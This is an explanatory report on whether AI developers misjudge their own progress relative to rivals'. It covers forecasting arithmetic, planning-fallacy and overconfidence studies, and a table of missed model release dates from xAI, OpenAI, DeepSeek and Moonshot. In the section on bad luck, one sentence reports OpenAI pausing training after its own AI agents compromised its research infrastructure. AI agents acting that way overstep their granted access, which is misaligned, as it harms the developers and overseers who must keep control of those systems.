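# Do AI developers forecast their own progress differently from their rivals' progress?

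## What would count as judging yourself and a rival differently?

AI companies often say what their systems will be able to do and by when. In October 2025, OpenAI gave September 2026 as its date for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher. Companies also say which of them is ahead and by how many months. A company that thinks a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, and some companies have safety policies under which their own duties depend on what rivals do.

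A developer (a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best level available) could pick a milestone and write down, on the same day, when it expects to reach it and when it expects its main competitor to. The milestone would be a stated capability or product with an arrival date that people can check. Once both companies have reached it, anyone can compare the forecasts with the actual dates. If the developer expected both arrivals six months too early, it was too optimistic about AI in general. If it expected its own arrival six months too early but was right about its competitor's, it was too optimistic about itself in particular and overestimated its lead.

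### Forecasts, targets and promotion

Scoring a date that a developer gives requires knowing whether it is a forecast, a target or a promotional claim. A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen, with a date or a probability. A target is a date that a developer sets as a goal, whether or not it expects to meet it. Textbooks on business forecasting warn against confusing the two. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* describes goals as "what you would like to have happen" and criticizes firms for often setting them without forecasting whether they are realistic. *Why does forecasting fail?* says that targets serve to motivate and coordinate people. Promotional claims are dates that a speaker picks for their effect on investors, customers or recruits, and to outsiders they look just like forecasts.

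The two dates in OpenAI's research intern announcement were described within about two days as a goal, a possibility and a prediction, which shows how hard it can be to separate targets from forecasts. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described a target when he wrote that the company had "set internal goals" for the dates and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", in a post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*. On the livestream a day earlier he had called the same dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. That sounds more like a forecast, though "plausible" could mean a 30% chance or a 70% one. The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* (2025) reported the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

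A missed target is not necessarily a bad forecast, so scoring it as one can be unfair. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reports that Google officially advised staff in the 2000s to set quarterly objectives that the company would meet 65% of the time. A team that followed this advice perfectly would miss about one objective in three, and an outsider who read every objective as a confident prediction would mistake those misses for bad forecasts. Some employees may have made the same mistake. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that new hires were too optimistic, especially about deadlines and demand for products, and suggest that these employees had perhaps not yet learned that the numbers were goals.

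"September" alone could be any of the three. Asking for a probability resolves this, because "September, and we give it 40%" is a forecast that somebody can score.

### The arithmetic

Forecast error is the predicted date minus the actual date, in months:

e = predicted date − actual date

A negative error means that the forecaster expected the milestone too early. The self-other gap, G, is the error about the rival minus the error about oneself:

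G = e(rival) − e(self)

Writing out both errors and regrouping the terms gives

G = [predicted(rival) − predicted(self)] − [actual(rival) − actual(self)]

The first bracket is the perceived lead, which is how many months before the rival the developer expects to reach the milestone. The second is the true lead, so G is the error in the perceived lead. G is positive when the developer overestimates its lead and negative when it underestimates it.

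Suppose Lab A reaches a milestone in month 24 and Lab B reaches it in month 28, so Lab A's true lead is 4 months. Lab A had predicted month 18 for itself and month 20 for Lab B, a lead of 2 months. Its errors are −6 for itself and −8 for Lab B, and G is −2. Lab A expected both labs to reach the milestone much too early, and it also underestimated its lead.

Now leave everything else alone and change only the date that Lab A gave for Lab B.

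| Lab A's date for Lab B | Error about B | Error about A | Perceived lead | True lead | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 20 | −8 | −6 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Month 22 | −6 | −6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Month 26 | −2 | −6 | 8 | 4 | +4 |

In the middle row, Lab A is equally optimistic about both labs, so its forecasts are each off by half a year but its estimate of its lead is exactly right. In the bottom row, its forecast about its rival is much better, off by 2 months instead of 8, but its estimate of its lead is worse, and the error is in Lab A's favor. A more accurate forecast about a rival does little to improve a lab's estimate of its lead if its forecast about itself is inaccurate.

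Optimism about both labs cancels out of the predicted lead only when it is the same number of months for each. If it is proportional, the lead looks smaller than it is. Suppose Lab A will really take 24 months and Lab B 28, but Lab A expects everything to take three quarters of the time it really takes. Lab A will then predict 18 months for itself and 21 for Lab B, a lead of 3 months instead of 4.

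Bad luck that delays both labs by the same number of months, such as a chip shortage, also drops out of G, but bad luck that hits only one lab does not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If a pause like that delays a milestone, it shifts the gap for everyone who had forecast when OpenAI would reach it, even if their forecasts were unbiased. A single G is therefore weak evidence of bias, but a habit of misjudgement would show up in the average over many milestones.

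Comparing both labs' forecasts can also reveal an error before the actual dates are known. Lab B's true lead over Lab A is the negative of Lab A's true lead over Lab B, so if both labs see the race correctly, their perceived leads must add up to zero. If Lab A believes it is 8 months ahead and Lab B believes it is only 1 month behind, their beliefs differ by 7 months and at least one of them is wrong. The actual dates are needed only to determine which.

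### The test one would like to run

In an ideal study, staff at several developers would privately forecast when their own firm and each rival will reach the same set of milestones, and researchers would score the forecasts later. Privacy would remove most of the reason to promote their own firm. Asking for probabilities would help separate what staff expect from the targets their managers have set. The study would need several firms because Lab B may be hard for anyone to predict. Researchers could test this by checking whether Lab B's own staff and staff at a third firm, Lab C, make errors about Lab B in the same direction as Lab A's staff.

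The milestones would have to be near enough for the forecasts to be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls for forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of who gets them right. Asking about each developer separately would be a small addition.

No known published study does this for AI developers. The closest precedent comes from Google and predates the present AI industry. In April 2005 Google started a prediction market, where employees bet on future events and the price of a bet worked as a probability. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz analysed its first two and a half years in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008). Each quarter the organisers opened 25 to 30 questions, each with two to five possible answers. Employees traded on the answers in a play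 currency called Goobles, which were converted at the end of the quarter into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. In all, 1,463 people placed at least one trade. Some questions concerned Google's own work, such as whether a project would finish on time, and others concerned the outside world.

The prices were fairly accurate overall, but traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. On questions with two answers, the answer that was better for Google traded at 46% on average but was correct only about 20% of the time. The study is relevant here because Cowgill and colleagues found this optimism only in matters that Google's employees controlled, such as finishing projects or opening offices, and not in questions about outside news. In a later paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found it only in questions about whether projects would finish on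 schedule, and found that traders tended to be pessimistic about outside news.

That is decent evidence that people at a technology company can be too optimistic about their own deadlines without being too optimistic about the rest of the world, but it isn't evidence about rivals. "Outside news" covered a mix of topics, and a bias there means that traders misjudged whether events would turn out well for Google, not that they expected a competitor too early or too late. One question was about another company's product, a new Intel-based Mac from Apple. Cowgill and Zitzewitz left that sort of question out of their measure of optimism because they could not say whether the product was good or bad for Google.

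The Google data also show that optimism can depend on who is asked and when. People who worked on a project, and their friends, bet on the optimistic side, while long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders. A 2% rise in Google's share price coincided with prices 3 to 4 points higher for the good outcomes, though the effect soon faded. The ideal test should therefore ask the questions about oneself and about the rival on the same day. The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period, which suggests that practice helps, so a company that makes forecasts all the time might show no gap at all.

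Part of the data for a modern version may already exist inside Google, where employees started a second play-money market in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, it drew over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees in about a year, and most of it is confidential. The same article quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying the problem with the first market was that the questions the company most wanted answered were so sensitive that anyone who looked at the price would have become an insider under securities law.

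Public betting sites can't fill this gap either, because the people who know the most aren't allowed to bet openly. In December 2025, four accounts on the site Polymarket made a combined total of over $13,000 by betting on the release date of an OpenAI model. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025) reports that more companies are extending their bans on trading with confidential information to cover such sites.

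### Why the public record is a poor substitute

The remaining evidence is public statements, release dates and surveys. Most of it can't be used to calculate G, which requires the same forecaster to predict both its own progress and a rival's. Release dates only allow a promise to be compared with its outcome. Surveys tend to compare people inside AI companies with people outside, or to treat the whole field as one. For example, AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* scored a survey that counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could do it, no matter which. Even where a developer has given dates for both its own progress and a rival's, the record has other problems.

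Vague terms are the worst obstacle to comparing forecasts. Many of the boldest forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* (2025) found that real-money traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during 2026, while traders on a play-money site gave about even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. These forecasts are compatible because announcing AGI and achieving it are different events. But if a developer uses a loose definition for itself and a strict one for its rival, its forecasts for the two can differ by years because of the definitions alone.

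Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks, are much better in this respect because they show exactly where a forecast went wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the typical forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and close on most of the other benchmarks. But one suspected cause of the Cybench error was that forecasters expected developers to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Anyone who forecasts a rival's score has to guess both what the rival can do and what it will publish.

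A subtler problem is that a developer may grade itself. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met its research intern goal on time. In the same post, it defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that one company had chosen the goal, the definition, the measurements and the grade. By OpenAI's figures, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but a stricter judge who wanted an intern that needs less help would record a later date for meeting the goal.

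A developer that grades its own work generously will look less self-flattering in the data. In the bottom row of the table, Lab A overrated its lead by 4 months. If it declares success in month 20 instead of month 24, its recorded error about itself becomes −2, the same as its error about Lab B. G then drops to zero, which hides the bias.

There are also too few cases. If developers overrate their leads by 4 months on average, and luck scatters the individual gaps with a standard deviation of 8 months, the average of four paired forecasts would have a standard error of 4 months. That is as large as the bias, so four pairs couldn't reliably distinguish it from zero. The bias would be two standard errors from zero with about sixteen pairs, but only if the pairs were independent, and forecasts by the same few firms about the same few years are not. Developers so rarely put a date on a rival's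 milestone in public that even sixteen pairs would be hard to collect.

The cases that surface are probably not a fair sample. A slipped launch makes a better story than a punctual one, so a collection built from press reports may contain too many misses. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it. Hits do get coverage, as when Fortune (2026) and Engadget both reported the research intern. Leaving out milestones that have not arrived is a more certain source of distortion. Such a milestone has no actual date and so no exact error, and an analyst who waits for one will omit it. But if Lab A forecast month 18 and the milestone has still not arrived after month 30, the error is already below −12. Omitting such cases removes some of the worst forecasts, and it also distorts G if more of them concern one side than the other.

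## Why might a developer's two forecasts err in different ways?

Psychologists have often found that people are too optimistic about their own deadlines, and this optimism could make a developer overestimate its lead. A developer could also misjudge its lead because it knows less about its rival than about itself, or claim a lead it doesn't believe in because the claim helps it with investors or governments. Depending on the explanation, the self-other gap, G, could be positive (the developer overestimates its lead) or negative (it underestimates its lead). Most of the experiments behind these explanations used students, so they suggest which errors to look for at AI developers but not how large those errors are.

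### Optimism about one's own plans

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis. On average, the students' best guess was that they needed another 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by the date they had given. When asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, they answered 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate. The averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

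The students might have been trying to look good, or naming a date they only hoped to meet. To check, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to forecast when they would finish coursework and everyday chores, and told some of them that the study would measure the accuracy of their forecasts. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that they believed their forecasts. On average, students were 74% sure that they would finish their coursework on time, but 37% did.

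In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while making their forecasts. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% about similar work in the past and 3% about things that might go wrong. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls this the inside view, in which people treat a problem as unique and base their forecast on their plan for it. Someone who takes the outside view starts instead from how long similar projects took.

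Kahneman's own example is a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how many more months the work would take. A colleague then compared the team with others that had attempted something similar, and the outlook was much worse. That outlook proved remarkably accurate, but in McKinsey Quarterly Kahneman called the accuracy "surely a fluke" and argued for the outside view on general grounds.

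People may find it easier to take the outside view of someone else's work. Buehler and colleagues tested this by asking 123 observers to forecast when other students would finish a computer assignment. Each observer saw one student's deadline and forecast, along with that student's plans, past completion times or both. The students expected to take 5.5 days, and the observers expected them to take 8.5. The students took 6.8 days, so their error was −1.3 days and the observers' was +1.7. If a developer made the students' error about itself and the observers' error about its rival, G would be +3 days.

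Nobody in this experiment forecast both their own work and someone else's, and nobody was competing, so it compares only insiders with outsiders. The observers were no more accurate than the students but erred in the opposite direction, apparently because they relied on the students' usual pattern and the students finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually finished such work. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when people take longer than they have in the past. By the same logic, a developer that relies on a rival's record will forecast the rival's progress too late if the rival has sped up and too early if it has slowed down.

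Later work casts doubt on whether insiders are generally more optimistic than outsiders. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) lists five earlier studies that compared the two groups' forecasts. Two, including the one by Buehler and colleagues, found that the people doing a task were more optimistic than observers, and three found no difference in bias. In one of those three, the people who were going to work on a software project forecast its completion more accurately than outsiders did.

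Roy and colleagues then ran a test with 216 students in pairs. A coin toss decided which student would do a task and which would watch, and both estimated how long it would take or had taken. Both tended to underestimate the time for counting 250 sheets of paper and overestimate the time for finding spelling mistakes in a short story. The researchers concluded that the errors came from how people remember the task and not from their involvement in it. If the same were true of AI milestones, a developer would err in the same direction about itself and its rival, and G would be small.

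But these tasks took only a few minutes. *Self-regulation of time* distinguishes forecasting how long a task takes to perform from forecasting the date it will be complete. Someone forecasting a date must also allow for interruptions and other commitments. Forecasts of AI milestones are also forecasts of dates, so the experiment with the computer assignment is the closer comparison, though completing a college assignment is very different from developing a frontier model.

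Professionals can also be realistic about their own part of a job but too optimistic about the whole. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021), nine orthopedic surgeons estimated the times for 759 operations. They underestimated the total time in the operating room by 17.3% but did not underestimate the time they would spend operating. A developer's researchers might likewise predict the timing of their experiments correctly but be wrong about when the chips will arrive.

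### Neglecting the competition

A developer could also overestimate its lead by failing to consider how good its rivals are. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran the classic experiment on this. Danková and Servátka (2019) describe it and try to replicate it in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*.

In each round, players received $10 and decided whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. Successful entrants shared $50, with more for those who ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. If the market had room for four and nine people entered, the losses of the bottom five canceled out the winnings of the top four. In half of the rounds, chance determined the ranking. In the other half, the ranking depended on how well players did on puzzles or a quiz. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling could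 not explain a difference between the two kinds. Players also forecast how many people would enter.

More players entered when the ranking depended on skill, and entry was highest in sessions where volunteers had learned from the invitation that skill would matter. Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the players' forecasts that the main cause was overconfidence, not a failure to foresee how many others would enter. Players seem to have overlooked that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good. AI developers could make the same mistake, since each attracts people who believe it can win. That would make G positive. But a player's decision to enter only reveals how he compares himself with others, so we can't tell from the experiment whether he overrates himself or underrates them.

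Six of the eight original sessions had only male players. When Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women, they found only very weak evidence that people entered too often when skill mattered. Telling volunteers about the skill contest in advance reduced entry. The women who volunteered for it entered less often than the men, which was reasonable because they did worse on the quiz about sports and current events. In a second experiment, which used addition problems, neither of the original effects appeared. These results don't rule out competition neglect among men like those in the original sessions, but they make it hard to treat competition neglect as a general law. People may also enter contests of skill because they enjoy them, in which case their entry is weak evidence of what they expect.

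### Knowing less about the rival

An unbiased forecaster could still misjudge a lead. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish between overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. They measure overrating as the difference a person believes exists between their own score and someone else's, minus the real difference. G is calculated the same way, with dates instead of quiz scores.

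Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about themselves and worse information about others. A sensible forecaster who knows little about something stays close to her earlier expectation, so she makes less extreme estimates about others than about herself.

Suppose Lab A initially expects any lab to need about 24 months to reach a milestone. Its early work then goes badly and points to 36 months. Lab A knows that this signal is noisy, so it moves its forecast for itself only three quarters of the way, to 33 months. The signal is even less informative about Lab B, because some of the trouble may be specific to Lab A. Lab A therefore moves its forecast for Lab B only halfway, to 30 months.

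These fractions are the best possible if the following assumptions hold. The variance in arrival times, in months squared, is 40 from the difficulty that all labs share and 20 from differences between labs. Noise in the signal has a variance of 20, and all three are normally distributed. The right weight on the signal is then (40 + 20)/80 = 3/4 for Lab A's own date and 40/80 = 1/2 for Lab B's. The table shows what happens if both labs need the same time and Lab A's signal is exactly right.

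| Actual time for both labs | Lab A's forecast for itself | Lab A's forecast for Lab B | Error about itself | Error about B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 33 | 30 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| 24 months | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 15 | 18 | +3 | +6 | +3 |

The labs are level, but Lab A thinks it is 3 months behind when the milestone is harder than expected and 3 months ahead when it is easier. Lab A has made the best use of what it knows in both cases.

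The same reasoning makes a real lead look smaller. Suppose Lab B takes the expected 24 months but Lab A is unusually fast and takes 18. With the same weights, Lab A forecasts 19.5 months for itself and 21 for Lab B, so it thinks it is 1.5 months ahead when its real lead is 6 months. An unusually slow lab underestimates how far behind it is.

These errors average out over all the outcomes that Lab A considered possible, but not necessarily over the milestones of a few years, because faster progress across the field would make many milestones easier than expected at the same time. An analyst could then find a positive average G among unbiased developers.

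Moore and Healy tested their account on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. Before each quiz, the students expected on average to get 5.36 questions right, and expected a randomly chosen earlier participant to do equally well. After the quiz, but before seeing the answers, they estimated both scores again. On hard quizzes, they overestimated their own score by 0.79 points but underrated themselves relative to the other person by 1.36. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own score by 0.22 points but overrated themselves relative to the other person by 0.48. As the theory predicts, taking the quiz changed their estimates of their own scores more than their estimates of the other person's, by an average of 3.43 points compared with 2.63.

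This is the best evidence here in one respect, because each person judged both themselves and someone else. But the students were estimating the results of a quiz they had already taken, while a developer forecasts unfinished work. Moore and Healy don't believe that people reason with perfect rationality. Their account only requires that people's estimates fall between what they expected beforehand and what the new evidence suggests.

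The students learned the real scores after every quiz, but their errors didn't steadily decline over the 18 rounds, whereas the optimism of Google's traders faded over time. The students were also overconfident, as the score ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the right score only 73% of the time. A developer might also give too narrow a range of dates for its rival.

Planning optimism and poor information about rivals are easiest to tell apart when a milestone turns out to be unexpectedly hard. In both cases a developer expects to reach the milestone sooner than it will, so its error about itself doesn't distinguish them. The developer should be less optimistic about its rival than about itself if the cause is planning optimism, and more optimistic about its rival if the cause is poor information.

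Information about a rival can also be out of date. Developers use models in-house that they have not released and that outsiders can't see. A developer that treats a rival's latest release as the rival's best model will forecast too late a date for the rival's next milestone, which makes G positive. A well-informed forecaster would allow for the delay between in-house use and release, but would have to guess its length.

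### Reasons to misstate a forecast

A company may also publish a forecast that it doesn't believe. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) sort the causes of forecasting errors into honest mistakes, deliberate misstatements and bad luck. They argue that people who promote a project may understate its costs to win funding over competing projects.

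A wrong forecast can be useful to a company for quite a while. When Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, raised money from the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel ended up costing twice the forecast, but the overruns did not emerge for a year and a half, and by then the share price had more than tripled.

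An inaccurate forecast alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was sincere. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe 44 chemical plants, built by firms such as 3M and Texaco, that cost on average more than twice their initial estimates. Managers were still underestimating costs at later stages. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat this as honest error by people who stick too closely to their first plan, but managers who wanted to keep their projects alive could have deliberately given the same low estimates.

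AI developers have several audiences with different interests. Investors, recruits and customers all prefer a company that will succeed soon and before its competitors, so a developer has a reason to give them early dates for itself and late ones for rivals. That makes G positive. When it deals with regulators, the same developer may prefer to make dangerous capabilities sound distant. It may also hide its progress to surprise a rival. Either motive makes its stated dates for itself too late and G negative.

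A developer may even benefit from making a rival look faster than it is. Governments are more likely to grant subsidies, loosen rules or restrict exports of AI chips if they believe a foreign competitor is about to catch up. A developer that wants such help has a reason to forecast early dates for the competitor's progress, which also makes G negative.

Suppose Lab A privately expects to reach a milestone in month 24 and Lab B to reach it in month 26, and both forecasts are right. Lab A tells investors that it will reach the milestone in month 20 and Lab B in month 28, which gives a G of +6. It tells legislators that it will reach the milestone in month 24 and Lab B in month 23, which gives a G of −3. An analyst who took either statement as Lab A's actual belief would find a bias that Lab A doesn't have, and the direction of that bias would depend on which statement the analyst used.

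The analyst can't simply correct for the motive, because the size of any exaggeration is unknown and may be zero. A developer that asks for export controls may really fear its rival. Developers also choose which forecasts to publish, so their published forecasts can give a misleading picture of what they believe even if each one is sincere.

Incentives can change beliefs as well as statements. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* assumes that people enjoy being optimistic about how easy a task will be. It reports that paying people for accurate forecasts reduces the planning fallacy, while rewarding them for finishing quickly makes it worse. A race rewards speed, so it might make a developer's staff sincerely more optimistic about their own work.

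Researchers with access to private forecasts could compare them with what the company said in public on the same day. If the two match, deliberate misstatement is unlikely. Researchers could also test which remedies improve the forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend comparison with similar past projects to correct honest optimism, and transparency, accountability and better incentives to correct deception. The table lists what each explanation predicts on its own, though several may apply at once in a real company.

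| Explanation | Error about self | Error about rival | G | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside view of one's own plans | Too early | Small, or too late if the rival has sped up | Positive | Private forecasts show the same error, and it shrinks when staff start from their own past delays |
| Neglect of the competition | Accurate or too early | Too late | Positive | Staff know how many rivals they have but underrate them |
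| Errors that come from the task itself | Early or late | Same direction as for self | Near zero | Insiders and outsiders make similar errors about the same milestone |
| Less information about the rival, on a harder milestone than expected | Too early | Even earlier | Negative | The gap shrinks as the developer learns more about the rival |
| Less information about the rival, on an easier milestone than expected | Too late | Even later | Positive | The same developer has a negative gap on milestones that prove hard |
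| Promotion to investors, recruits or customers | Too early | Too late | Positive | Private forecasts show a smaller lead than public ones |
| Reassuring regulators or hiding progress | Too late | Accurate | Negative | Private dates for itself are earlier than public ones |
| Seeking subsidies, export controls or looser rules | Accurate | Too early | Negative | Private dates for the rival are later than those it gives officials |

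## Do models come out when their developers say they will?

Release dates are the easiest of a developer's forecasts to check because releases are public. Most models in the cases below came late, usually by days or weeks. But Grok 5, from Elon Musk's AI company, is more than 11 months overdue and accounts for most of the total delay. These cases only show developers' errors about their own models, not about their rivals'.

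### Nine promises

The table covers nine releases for which a developer gave a date or a short period. The slip is how many months late a model came out, or the forecast error with the sign reversed. A model promised for mid-July counts as late only after 20 July, and one promised for the end of the year only after 31 December. If a developer changed its date, the table uses the earlier one.

| Developer | Release | When it gave the date | Date it gave | Actual release | Slip in months |
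|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 1.6 |
| xAI | Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Not out by 7 December 2026 | At least 11.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 24 May 2026 | Within three weeks | 8 July 2026 | 0.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Late July 2026 | Around 7 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.8 | Mid-November 2026 | About the end of November | Still in testing on 7 December 2026 | At least 0.2 |
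| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 April 2025 | Within a couple of weeks | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Open-weight model | Spring 2025 | End of June 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4, official version | 29 June 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 weights | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 0 |

Musk's company xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, has the longest record. In July 2024 he said Grok 3 would be out by the end of the year, but VOI's *XAI Failed To Launch AI Grok 3 Model On Time* found no sign of a launch when the deadline passed. Grok 5 has been delayed much longer. In August 2025 Musk wrote that it would be out "before the end of this year", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5*. That November he told an investment conference to expect it in early 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in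 2026* reported. On 10 November 2026 he thought it might need another two or three months, and it was still not out on 7 December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

Musk's predicted wait for Grok 5 shrank by only about half in 15 months. He predicted a wait of just under five months in August 2025, up to four and a half months in November 2025, and two or three months in November 2026. If his latest estimate is right, Grok 5 will come out a little over a year after the first date he predicted.

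His dates for smaller models have been much more accurate, especially the later ones. In late May 2026 he expected a new model in two to three weeks, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). That model apparently became Grok 4.5, which took over six weeks to come out. He later named 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and the model came out a day early, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reported that day.

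Grok 4.6 followed the same pattern. Musk gave a release date of around 7 August (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*). On 4 August he told investors that the model would come out the following week (钛媒体, *Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练*), and it did (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*). In mid-November he spoke of a limited rollout of Grok 4.8 and another week or two of polishing. On 6 December, after those two weeks had passed, Schock found no official release date (2026, *Grok 4.8*).

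In February 2025, OpenAI said it would not release its o3 model separately. In April, Altman changed the plan, saying that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, would come out in a couple of weeks and that GPT-5 would be delayed. Both models came out on time, 12 days later. OpenAI was less punctual with its open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, first promised it "in the coming months", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 1 April. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had planned to release it before the end of June but postponed it to later in the summer. Willison reviewed it on 5 August.

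The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already released a preview of V4 when it promised the official version for mid-July 2026 (TechNode, *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing*, 2026). Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released the smaller version, V4-Flash, on 31 July without the larger V4-Pro. V4-Pro followed on 12–13 August, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Counting V4-Flash as the release would halve DeepSeek's delay to 0.4 months.

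Moonshot, another Chinese developer, promised in its Kimi announcement of 16 July 2026 to release the full weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, confirms that they came out that day. But people could already use K3 in Moonshot's app by then, so the company was forecasting how long it would take to publish an existing model, which is much easier than forecasting how long it will take to build one.

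### Dates too vague to miss

GPT-5 isn't in the table because OpenAI never gave a date precise enough to score. In February 2025, Altman answered "weeks / months" when asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would come out (Willison, 2025). In April he said GPT-5 would take "a few months", which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) treated as a delay. GPT-5 came out on 7 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*), which was 1.1 months late if "a few" means three, but early if it means five.

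Nolan's *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (2025) noted that Altman had usually avoided giving dates for GPT-5. Other developers have also kept quiet about release dates. In April 2026, DeepSeek was reportedly aiming to release V4 late that month, but the company had said nothing about it publicly, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026).

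Meta's Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, is the hardest case to score. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed it first to June and then to the "fall or later". But *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) points out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Behemoth therefore missed an internal plan that outsiders know about only from the Journal's report. Scoring it alongside Musk's public promises would mix internal plans with public ones.

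### One company's record

| Developer | Scored releases | Median slip in months | Mean slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| All except xAI | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The figures that include xAI are minimums because Grok 5 and Grok 4.8 are still unreleased and their delays are growing. The xAI median will stay at 0.8 months if Grok 4.8 comes out before about Christmas. The medians for the other developers mean very little because each is based on only one or two releases. Adding GPT-5 would put OpenAI's median anywhere from 0 to 1.1 months, depending on how many months "a few months" means.

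xAI accounts for 88% of all the delay in the table, and Grok 5 alone for 70%. Without Grok 5, the mean slip falls from 1.8 months to 0.6. Anyone who cites the average as a fact about AI developers is mostly citing a fact about one model.

The choice of cases probably exaggerates xAI's share of missed release dates. Musk often announces dates publicly, and companies that don't announce dates can't miss them. The table has no releases from Anthropic or Google, although TMTPOST's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) reported that both had delays similar to Grok 3's. The table also can't show how often developers are late, because it includes Grok 3 and Grok 5 for their notoriety and Kimi K3 to balance them with a punctual release.

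The length of a delay seems to depend more on how far ahead the developer gave the date than on which developer gave it. The three models promised furthest ahead, Grok 3, Grok 5 and OpenAI's open-weight model, all slipped by more than a month. The six promised about three weeks ahead or less have slipped by between 0 and 0.8 months so far, partly because there is less to get wrong in three weeks. But short-range dates can be just as wrong in proportion to the time allowed. DeepSeek gave itself about three weeks to finish releasing V4 and took more than six, while Grok 3 took only about a quarter longer than Musk had predicted. Capability roadmaps cover years, so the long-range cases are the better guide to them.

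### Bad forecasts and other causes of delay

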